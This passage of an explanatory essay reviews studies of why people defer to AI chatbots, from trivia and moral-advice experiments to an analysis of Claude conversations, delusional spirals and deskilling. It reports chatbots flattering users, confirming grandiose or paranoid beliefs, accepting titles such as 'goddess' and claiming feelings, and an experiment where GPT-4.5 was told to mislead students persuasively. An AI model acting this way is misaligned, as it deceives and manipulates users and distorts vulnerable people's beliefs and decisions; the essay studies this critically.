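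In the later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third and fourth experiments, a reminder of these terms appeared with every question. In the fourth, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer: no AI / AI | Answered correctly: no AI / AI |
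|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

When a wrong answer costs nothing, people have little reason not to pass on whatever the AI suggests, so the rows with money at stake are more informative. In the second experiment, the average results would mean a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it. Someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

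The number of correct answers fell by more than half when no money was at stake. If the AI had only given people something to type when they had no idea, it would have replaced blanks with errors and left that number unchanged, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. Yet in the second experiment, average confidence without stakes rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

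The design rules out the objection that deferring worked, but not the objection that deferring was sensible given what the participants knew. They had no warning that the AI would fail these questions, they got no feedback, and many had presumably had good answers from chatbots before. They over-deferred, because the AI was almost never right on these questions, but they may not have been unreasonable to do so.

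The experiments also can't show how often people go wrong in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some of the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were frequently right about the rest, so people who accepted answers just as readily from a better model might have done fairly well. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM Think interviewed Capraro, and it covers only film trivia with a few cents at stake.

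Capraro told IBM Think that the participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people who take advice from another person usually move only part of the way towards it. The contrast is suggestive, but his experiments had no group that took advice from a human. Many studies of human advice ask for numerical estimates, so people can start with their own figure and adjust it. Someone who has never noticed what Monica drives has no initial answer to adjust, and might believe a confident stranger as readily as an AI.

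### Past success and visible errors

Marcoccia and colleagues leave open why people accept AI answers. People may trust the AI, or seeing an answer on the screen may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent writing may reduce the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. Trust seems the most natural explanation, since people might accept wrong answers because earlier ones were right.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by varying how often an AI was right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was in fact GPT-4.5 instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer. Over the first four conversations, the advisor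 was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95 per cent adopted the adviser's answer if it had always been right, 80 per cent if its record was mixed and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked questions on which the students were unsure. So four errors in a row reduced the adviser's influence without ending it. Across all the fifth conversations, the students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

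Without feedback, an AI's record of right or wrong answers made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded people. An AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that had always been right did so 38 per cent of the time. Past success therefore can't fully explain why people accept AI answers. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to be high from the start and to fall when people saw evidence of errors.

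This helps reconcile two older findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would serve them better than the alternative. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. If aversion depends on seeing the mistake, it will seldom protect people who ask a chatbot about things they don't know and never find out whether the answer was right.

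People who do notice errors may still misjudge their cause. The always-wrong adviser was GPT-4.5 with instructions to mislead students. The students it advised could tell that it was often wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

### Fluency, confidence and displayed reasoning

Shaw and Nave think people accept AI answers because they treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it, since every answer in them was fluent and confident.

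Jones and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of fluency. In another of their experiments, some people talked with the AI while others saw only a statement of which answer it recommended. Conversation was substantially more persuasive, so something beyond the recommendation itself must have influenced people. That need not have been fluency, because a conversation also contains arguments, replies to objections and compliments, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade people of a wrong answer, so it would probably do so less often than the AI in these experiments.

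*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people judging whether an event happened rely heavily on how confident a witness sounds, even when the witness's account contradicts itself. People may well treat a chatbot's confidence the same way, but the research was on human witnesses.

Lack and colleagues are mainly concerned with the reasoning that many chatbots now show before an answer. A passage such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" sounds like a person thinking aloud. They mention research in which an explanation with random content raised trust in an AI.

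Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning makes it natural to see a chatbot as something that could exercise judgement, but that people defer to it only if they also believe its judgement is better than theirs. Everyone agrees that other people can think, for example, but hardly anyone would ask a randomly chosen person to calculate a drug dose. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment of their own.

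### Attributed intelligence and low effort

Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so a good conversation was strong evidence of a mind. In a 2026 literature review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, much as people see faces in clouds. They think people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. In the 1960s, users already credited Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA with understanding and empathy that it didn't have.

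Seeing a mind in an AI doesn't by itself lead people to defer to it, as Lack and colleagues point out, but people do seem to rate AI's judgement highly. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. However, the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. In the first experiment, the instructions never said that the adviser was an AI, so it persuaded students without any open appeal to AI's reputation.

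Shaw and Nave found a closer link between attitudes and behaviour. In Study 1, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about three and a half times the odds of following faulty advice. But they measured trust after the test, when using the AI might already have changed it, and a correlation can't show that trust caused people to follow the advice.

Asking an AI is also easier than thinking. People who enjoy effortful thought, which psychologists call need for cognition, used the chat less in Study 1 and did better when it was faulty. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment also asked for less advice when errors cost them money, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The time limit in Study 2 fits this explanation less well. People in a hurry have the most to gain from a shortcut, but they consulted the AI no more often, perhaps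 because typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

Low effort probably does more to explain why people don't check an answer. According to Lack and colleagues, fewer than one per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Some of those who don't click may not believe the summary, or may not care enough to find out whether it's right, so the figure doesn't show how many people believe what they read.

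### Using AI despite distrusting it

What people say about AI is a poor guide to what they do with it, so even those who say they distrust it may accept its answers. Pew found general unease about AI among American adults, but someone can worry about AI and still believe its answer to a question about tax.

Distrust of AI is especially common in moral matters. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes a study by Myers and Everett, who found that people expect AI moral advisers to be utilitarian, judging actions by the total good they do, and trust such advisers less. People also rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when the advice was identical.

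Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether this distrust makes any difference. They gave 189 British participants six everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma, and the researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to the philosopher did not influence their answers more.

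When the words were the same, whether people thought a machine or an expert had written them made no detectable difference. The higher success rate of AI advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues may therefore owe more to what the AI wrote than to any belief about AI, such as the belief that it is intelligent.

In a second study, 490 people first tried an "AdviceAI" that gave either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from -50 to 50, people rated the useless version at -33 and the useful one at 38. Both groups then received the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma they had already judged. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, and the AI's earlier performance made no significant difference.

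A third study counts against the idea that these results came from people weighing the reasons they read. Landes and colleagues had an AI give good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, though absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people decide whether to defer one answer at a time, accepting advice that seems good enough and rejecting advice that is plainly silly. The study also casts some doubt on the view that people accept an AI's answers because it shows its reasoning, at least on moral questions.

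People are more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about asking its advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers, based on each person's answers to a questionnaire on values. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, people most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite decision, so they weren't simply looking for agreement. For new tasks, they chose to consult none of the advisers 12 per cent of the time, and to let none of them act on their behalf 38 per cent of the time. The tasks were hypothetical, so refusing to delegate left people with no extra work.

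The factual experiments also fit the idea that people judge answers one at a time, although Shaw and Nave found a link between trusting AI and following it, which suggests that attitudes matter there too. In Study 1, people rejected 20 per cent of faulty advice and 7 per cent of accurate advice, so they caught some errors. But many people find the error in that study convincing, and few participants in the film experiments could have known that a plausible colour was wrong. People who accept whatever seems reasonable will reject an absurd answer, such as a recommendation of interpretive dance, but will miss a plausible error, such as the claim that the ball costs ten cents.

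## When users treat a chatbot as a master or guru

Some users decide to defer to a chatbot before they ask it anything, and a few call it Master. These users ask it whether they may go to sleep, whether to leave a spouse and whether they are good people. Landes and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that people decide whether to defer to an AI one answer at a time.

Discipleship is lasting deference to one source across many parts of life, including questions of value. A driver who relies on a chatbot for a torque setting is not a disciple, even if the figure is wrong and he never checks it. He may ask fifty such questions a day and still judge the chatbot by whether its answers get him what he wants. A disciple also takes his goals from his source, so he has no independent goals to judge its advice by and will find bad advice much harder to recognise.

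### What a disciple gives up

The sociologist Max Weber held that people accept authority because of legal rules, tradition or charisma. A charismatic leader's followers believe he has exceptional or even supernatural gifts, whether or not he does. His authority lasts as long as they recognise it, and they may desert him if the miracles or victories stop. Weber was writing about people, but a user who credits a chatbot with extraordinary insight gives it much the same standing. The chatbot can reinforce that impression many times a day because it answers almost any question fluently.

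The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China, and other writers later applied his account to religious cults. Such groups control what members hear from outside and press them to give up their privacy by confessing. They also teach that when a member's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience must be wrong, so members stop counting what they have seen for themselves as evidence.

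A chatbot resembles a guru only in part. Its users have no fellow disciples to shame them, and nobody comes looking for them if they stop using it. A chatbot has no aims of its own comparable to the money, sex or power over followers that a guru may want, although the company behind it has commercial ones. The lack of a group offers some protection but also creates a risk, because a chatbot can help each user develop a private doctrine that nobody else ever sees. A guru's followers share a doctrine, which outsiders can read and former members can denounce.

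### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to measure how often chatbot users hand over their judgement. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species (reality distortion). It might lead him to put economic needs above wildlife when he doesn't really hold that view (value judgement distortion). Or he might ask it to write his public comment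 and submit something that misstates his position (action distortion).

People's true values are seldom clear from a chat log, so the researchers mainly measured distortion potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. They also looked for four "amplifying factors", which are harmless in themselves but may make distortion more likely. One is authority projection, in which a user treats an AI as a superior whose judgement ranks above their own.

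Language models read the conversations instead of people, which kept them private. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven measures, following long written instructions with examples. It also described what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases quoted in these summaries illustrate what users and the AI wrote but are not their exact words.

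Anthropic's own account of the study gives these rates for severe cases:

| Measure | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
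| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of distortion.

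The risk was greatest in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development.

### Users who call the AI master

Sharma and colleagues told the classifier to count authority projection only when users explicitly put the AI above themselves, such as by writing "you know better than me". Asking "what do you think?" twenty times or following every piece of advice doesn't count. At the severe level, users may call the AI their sovereign, describe themselves as its servant or child, or seek its blessing before they act.

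The measure therefore misses users who obey the chatbot without saying so. Some of them appear under action distortion instead. In one group of severe action distortion cases, users took the AI's direction on medical treatment, money, parenting and spiritual practice, and often came back to report and get their next instructions.

The researchers took 539 conversations that showed authority projection and sorted them by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert or mentor, with a title such as "Sensei". Other users called the AI Master, addressed it as a goddess, or made it their "Daddy" or husband. Some sought its permission to ask a question ("may this subordinate ask") and described themselves as useless without the AI.

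The second most common role had the user as master and the AI as servant, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. The classifier was instructed to rate such cases as "none" but flagged them anyway, so part of the count is plainly error.

Role play probably inflates the figure further. The instructions for reality distortion exclude role play, but those for authority projection don't. The summary of one master-and-servant group mentions creative role play and "pet-play" scenarios. Some users addressed the AI as Nyarlathotep, a god invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and probably not all of them meant it. Others called it Prabhupada, after the guru who founded the Hare Krishna movement, which seems more sincere.

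The rates are another sign of the problem. On every other measure, severe cases were the rarest, but severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate (1 in 3,900 against roughly 1 in 8,500). Because the instructions list titles such as "master" as a mark of the severe level, a user who is only playing may count as severe.

Pretence and belief can also overlap. In one group of users with a severe romantic attachment to an AI, over half said the relationship was real, not role play. A person may start obeying an AI as a game and end up taking its advice about his savings. We can't tell from the published summaries how many of the 539 conversations were games, so 1 in 3,900 is a poor estimate of how often people sincerely treat Claude as a master.

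### Obeying a flatterer

Users may treat a sycophantic chatbot as a master, even though it tells them what they want to hear, because they may not recognise their own opinion when the chatbot repeats it. For example, a man who half suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him describes their behaviour to a chatbot, and it replies "CONFIRMED". He supplied both the suspicion and the evidence, but he now thinks an authority has examined the case and agreed with him.

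Suppose he was 10 per cent sure at first, which is odds of one to nine. He believes that the chatbot judges such questions correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not he is right, so its agreement should multiply his odds by nine. One confirmation brings him to 50 per cent. If it agrees twice more and he counts each reply as fresh evidence, he reaches 90 and then nearly 99 per cent. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whatever the truth was, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 10 per cent. Even if the chatbot is honest, its three replies are not independent of one another, so he should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

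A chatbot that flatters its users is also easy to obey, because it approves of nearly everything. A human teacher sometimes forbids what a disciple wants to do, and the disciple must submit or leave. Such a chatbot seldom forces that choice, so its authority goes untested. In Max Weber's account, a prophet risks losing his followers when a prophecy fails. That risk is much lower for a chatbot that endorses claims nobody can check, such as a divine calling.

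When a chatbot's answer matches what a user wanted to hear, he may take the match as a sign. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how safely language models respond to deluded users, includes a script for a simulated user who believes he has a spiritual mission. The script has him tell the chatbot that it said exactly what he needed to hear and that this "can't be random". The researchers wrote the line, so it is not evidence of what real users say, but it clearly illustrates the mistake, because an answer that suits someone perfectly should make him suspect flattery.

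Claude's conversations fit this explanation fairly well. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion potential most often arose through sycophantic validation, and that outright invention was rare. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations. In conversations about values and actions, it mostly stayed at the same level. Perhaps a user whose belief is confirmed comes back with a bigger one, while a user who wants a message to send to his ex takes it and asks for another.

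But sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. One group of heavily dependent users asked the AI questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Someone who asks that wants the AI to decide, and has no opinion for it to agree with. A more honest chatbot would give these users better advice, but they would still defer to it. Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users also give up their judgement voluntarily and Claude goes along with it.

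### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion.

Users' approval depended on whether they noticed that something had gone wrong. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval of conversations with signs of this kind was well below average, partly because regret was one of the main signs the classifier used to identify them. Approval was still above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, since someone who thinks he has uncovered a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that helped him.

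Users rated whole conversations, so they may have liked the warmth or detail of the replies. The ratings therefore don't prove that people want AI to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them. Still, if users had disliked these conversations at the time, the ratings should have been lower.

Companies often train their models on people's preferences, so if users prefer flattery, the next model could be more flattering. The researchers tested one part of this process, the preference model, which is a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. The preference model neither favoured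 disempowering replies, as Claude's users apparently did, nor selected against them.

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe distortion potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but continued for months. It may also reflect a change in which conversations users rate. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, users send fewer complaints about bad code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes, so the trend is weak evidence that deference itself is growing.

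### From a spiritual question to a mission

In one group of severe cases, users came to believe that they had a special place in the universe. The summary combines many conversations, each of roughly 25 to more than 200 exchanges, and describes a common course:

1. The user asks a spiritual question.
2. He suggests that he may have some special role, and the AI agrees in emphatic terms ("you ARE", "this is MASSIVE").
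3. He treats the agreement as independent confirmation and makes a larger claim, for instance that he is a time-traveller or a divine incarnation.
4. The AI affirms that too and supplies details, and together they build a mythology around him.
5. He cites coincidences, or similar answers from other chatbots, as further proof.

According to the summary, the AI never suggested that he test the belief or speak to a professional. The other chatbots add little at the fifth step, since they may flatter him in the same way. The user ranks himself far above ordinary people, but he still depends on the chatbot because its word is the main evidence for his rank.

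In a related group, users accepted what the AI told them about their past lives and divine identities and based major life decisions on it. They wrote things like "you are my guru", and the AI often accepted titles such as "goddess" or presented itself as a divine guide.

These accounts come from a model's summaries, but people have read similar conversations in full. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. One man talked with a chatbot about the drug DMT, the misdiagnosis of mental illness, and his supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics. He then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

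A language model labelled the 391,562 messages in the logs after the researchers had drawn up the categories and checked a sample. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. All 19 users at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with its successor, GPT-5.

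*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Grandiose beliefs appear in 32.4 per cent of the reports and belief in AI consciousness in 30.8 per cent. Grandiose beliefs are more common in second-hand reports (45.6 per cent) than in first-hand ones (20.0 per cent). This may be because people who knew the user write only about the worst cases, or because users who believe they have a cosmic mission don't think of it as a symptom.

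All these people came to the researchers' attention because something had gone wrong, so the percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Chat logs also can't show that the chatbot caused the delusion. Moore and colleagues point out that machines have long featured in delusions, and cite a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. Unlike that machine, a chatbot replies, and one that tells a frightened or elated person that they are right could plausibly make matters worse, even if they were already unwell.

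### Religious uses of chatbots

Religious use of chatbots is often much less dramatic. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online forum posts, describes users who asked an AI to evaluate religious doctrines and treated its replies as a kind of logical authority. One felt that the system was confirming his conclusions, then remarked how easily it could reinforce a strong theological claim without a credible religious source. Other posters objected that an AI has no spiritual authority, that it reflects the biases of human writing, and that comfort is not the point of a spiritual question. Forum posts can't show how common either attitude is, but they show that some users argue about a chatbot's authority before accepting it.

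Sharma and colleagues tried not to count ordinary religious practice as distortion. In their instructions, they note that many people use astrology, tarot or religious guidance as a prompt for reflection, and they describe this as healthy. They count it as distortion when the AI presents such a framework as literal fact, especially if this overrides evidence on health, money or safety. For example, it would be distortion for a chatbot to tell someone to stop taking a medicine because of his birth chart, but not to explain a parable to a Christian who asked about it.

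Between these two examples, they found users who kept returning to Claude to have it interpret dreams, angel numbers and signs from God. Many had dismissed human guides, and one summary includes the phrase "above my teachers". But some of these users still prayed on their own or occasionally went to church. In another group, the AI read tarot cards and turned them into instructions such as "don't send" and "call tomorrow". A human card reader can do the same, but usually charges for it and isn't available at all hours.

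### Low rates and uncertain harm

These cases are very rare, but the researchers point out that chatbots operate on a huge scale. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. Gurus also fail to win over most of the people they encounter. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies") and found that most people who attended its workshops never joined.

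However, the rates count conversations, not people. Suppose the average user had ten conversations that week. If every case of severe authority projection came from a different person, about 1 user in 390 would be affected. If each affected person had ten such conversations, it would be 1 in 3,900, and fewer still if they had more than ten each. The study did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so we can't tell from it which estimate is closer. We also can't distinguish a lasting habit of deference from one bad evening, because a habit shows only over time.

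Because the rates are so low, even a few false alarms matter. The classifier rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter, or roughly 1 in 100, as having severe reality distortion potential. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 100 harmless conversations, errors could account for the entire figure. When the researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, the two agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level of each other 96 per cent of the time. That agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. The detailed summaries make it unlikely that every case is false, and the first filter also discarded about 12 per cent of relevant cases in a test. The true rate could therefore be lower or higher than the published one.

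A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who shapes what the patient knows and which treatments are available, and usually does him good. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. They found no confirmed case for value judgements. They reasonably regard these figures as a probable minimum, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never go back and tell it, so nobody has measured how often the potential leads to harm. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with these signs. That is what one would expect if obedience makes bad advice more dangerous, but people in trouble may also be quicker to look for a master.

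The main study covered only conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Anthropic's own models rated them. A model that mistakes flattery for kindness when talking to users may make the same mistake when rating conversations, which would make the reported rates too low. Anthropic also has an interest in how its product looks, although it published some unflattering findings in this study. The researchers have released their instructions, so other companies could run the same test on their own data. Their rates may well differ. About 40 per cent of Claude's conversations concerned software development, where the risk was smallest, and a chatbot used more for company or advice might have more users who treat it as a master or guru.

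### Choosing to obey

Some people want a master, and adults may choose to have one. Few people would call novice monks victims just because they take vows of obedience. Sharma and colleagues say they don't want to treat such relationships as an illness. By their definition, deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic values or actions that don't fit the person's values. They see more danger where people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

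A novice monk can find out what the order teaches, see how older monks have turned out, and usually leave before taking final vows, but a chatbot's user often doesn't know what he is agreeing to. If he thinks he is submitting to a wiser mind and mostly gets his own opinions back, he has not chosen the relationship he is in. Someone who knows that the chatbot flatters him and enjoys calling it Master anyway has chosen it, so the objection holds in his case.

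Such a choice is also harder to revise when nobody else is around to question it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. High-control groups often cut members off from friends and family, but some of these users were probably alone before they began relying on Claude. Isolated users may have only the chatbot to ask whether they should stop obeying it.

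## What a person loses by handing over judgement

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to cross his own city without it, though he may never miss the skill. He still chooses his destination and reaches it, though he will be late if his phone dies. He probably doesn't know why the route took him round the ring road, and he has little reason to care.

A woman has to decide whether her father, who has dementia, should move into a care home. She describes the situation to a chatbot, it recommends the move, and she arranges it without thinking about it further. She is as able to think it through as ever, so she has lost no skill. But the decision depended on how much she owes her father and how much of her own life she is willing to give up for him, and she let the chatbot settle both.

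People who hand over judgement can therefore lose the skill to judge unaided, an understanding of why a belief is true, or their part in forming their own values. The driver gave up skill and understanding with little harm, because he still chose the destination. An ambulance driver would take a bigger risk, since a patient might die if the device failed. The harm from a lost skill depends on how often the tool fails and what happens when it does. The sister has lost her part in forming her own values, even if the chatbot never fails and its advice was good.

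### Evidence on unaided skill

The clearest evidence that AI use lowers unaided performance comes from experiments that randomly assign people to use it or not. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with access did 48 per cent better during practice, but scored 17 per cent lower than the others in an exam that everyone sat unaided. The trial supports the claim that access caused students to learn less, but it doesn't show that they lost a skill they already had.

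*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect within a single experiment. In a reading-comprehension task, 85 people had an AI's help at first and 83 did not. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The people who had lost the AI solved 76 per cent of these on average, compared with 89 per cent for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems, and earlier experiments showed the same pattern. The gap probably reflects effort more than ability, because people don't forget how to read a passage during an experiment.

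*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for lasting effects in a commercial learning platform's records over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the researchers rely on the fact that chatbots solve some problems more easily than others and that students do some of their work under supervision. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises what appears to be the same study, which covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years. Study time on problems that AI could easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and students did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they had retained. This is good but indirect evidence that AI use caused the changes, since any other explanation would have to account for why they came at that time and on those problems in particular.

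The main evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The date of an examination determined whether the software was used, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

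The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall in the detection rate. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors performed just as well. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. This could mean that the patients had changed, or that the doctors had become less attentive in general. But the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The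 number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian study, published in June 2026, found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least five millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row can be compared:

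| Share of examinations with a finding | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept some of their improvement, but most of the gain disappears after adjustment for differences such as the older patients they saw in the last phase. This study wasn't randomised either. For experienced doctors, a lasting fall of up to about five percentage points is still within its margin of error.

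The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI has gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have grown used to the AI's help and looked less carefully without it, much as the readers in the comprehension experiment gave up sooner. That would still be bad for the patients they saw on days without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

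Claims that AI weakens thinking in general rest on weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. Difficulty quoting is to be expected, though, when people didn't write the sentences themselves. A fourth session tested for lasting harm by having some of the ChatGPT users write unaided, and they showed reduced connectivity. But only 18 people took part, including those who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT.

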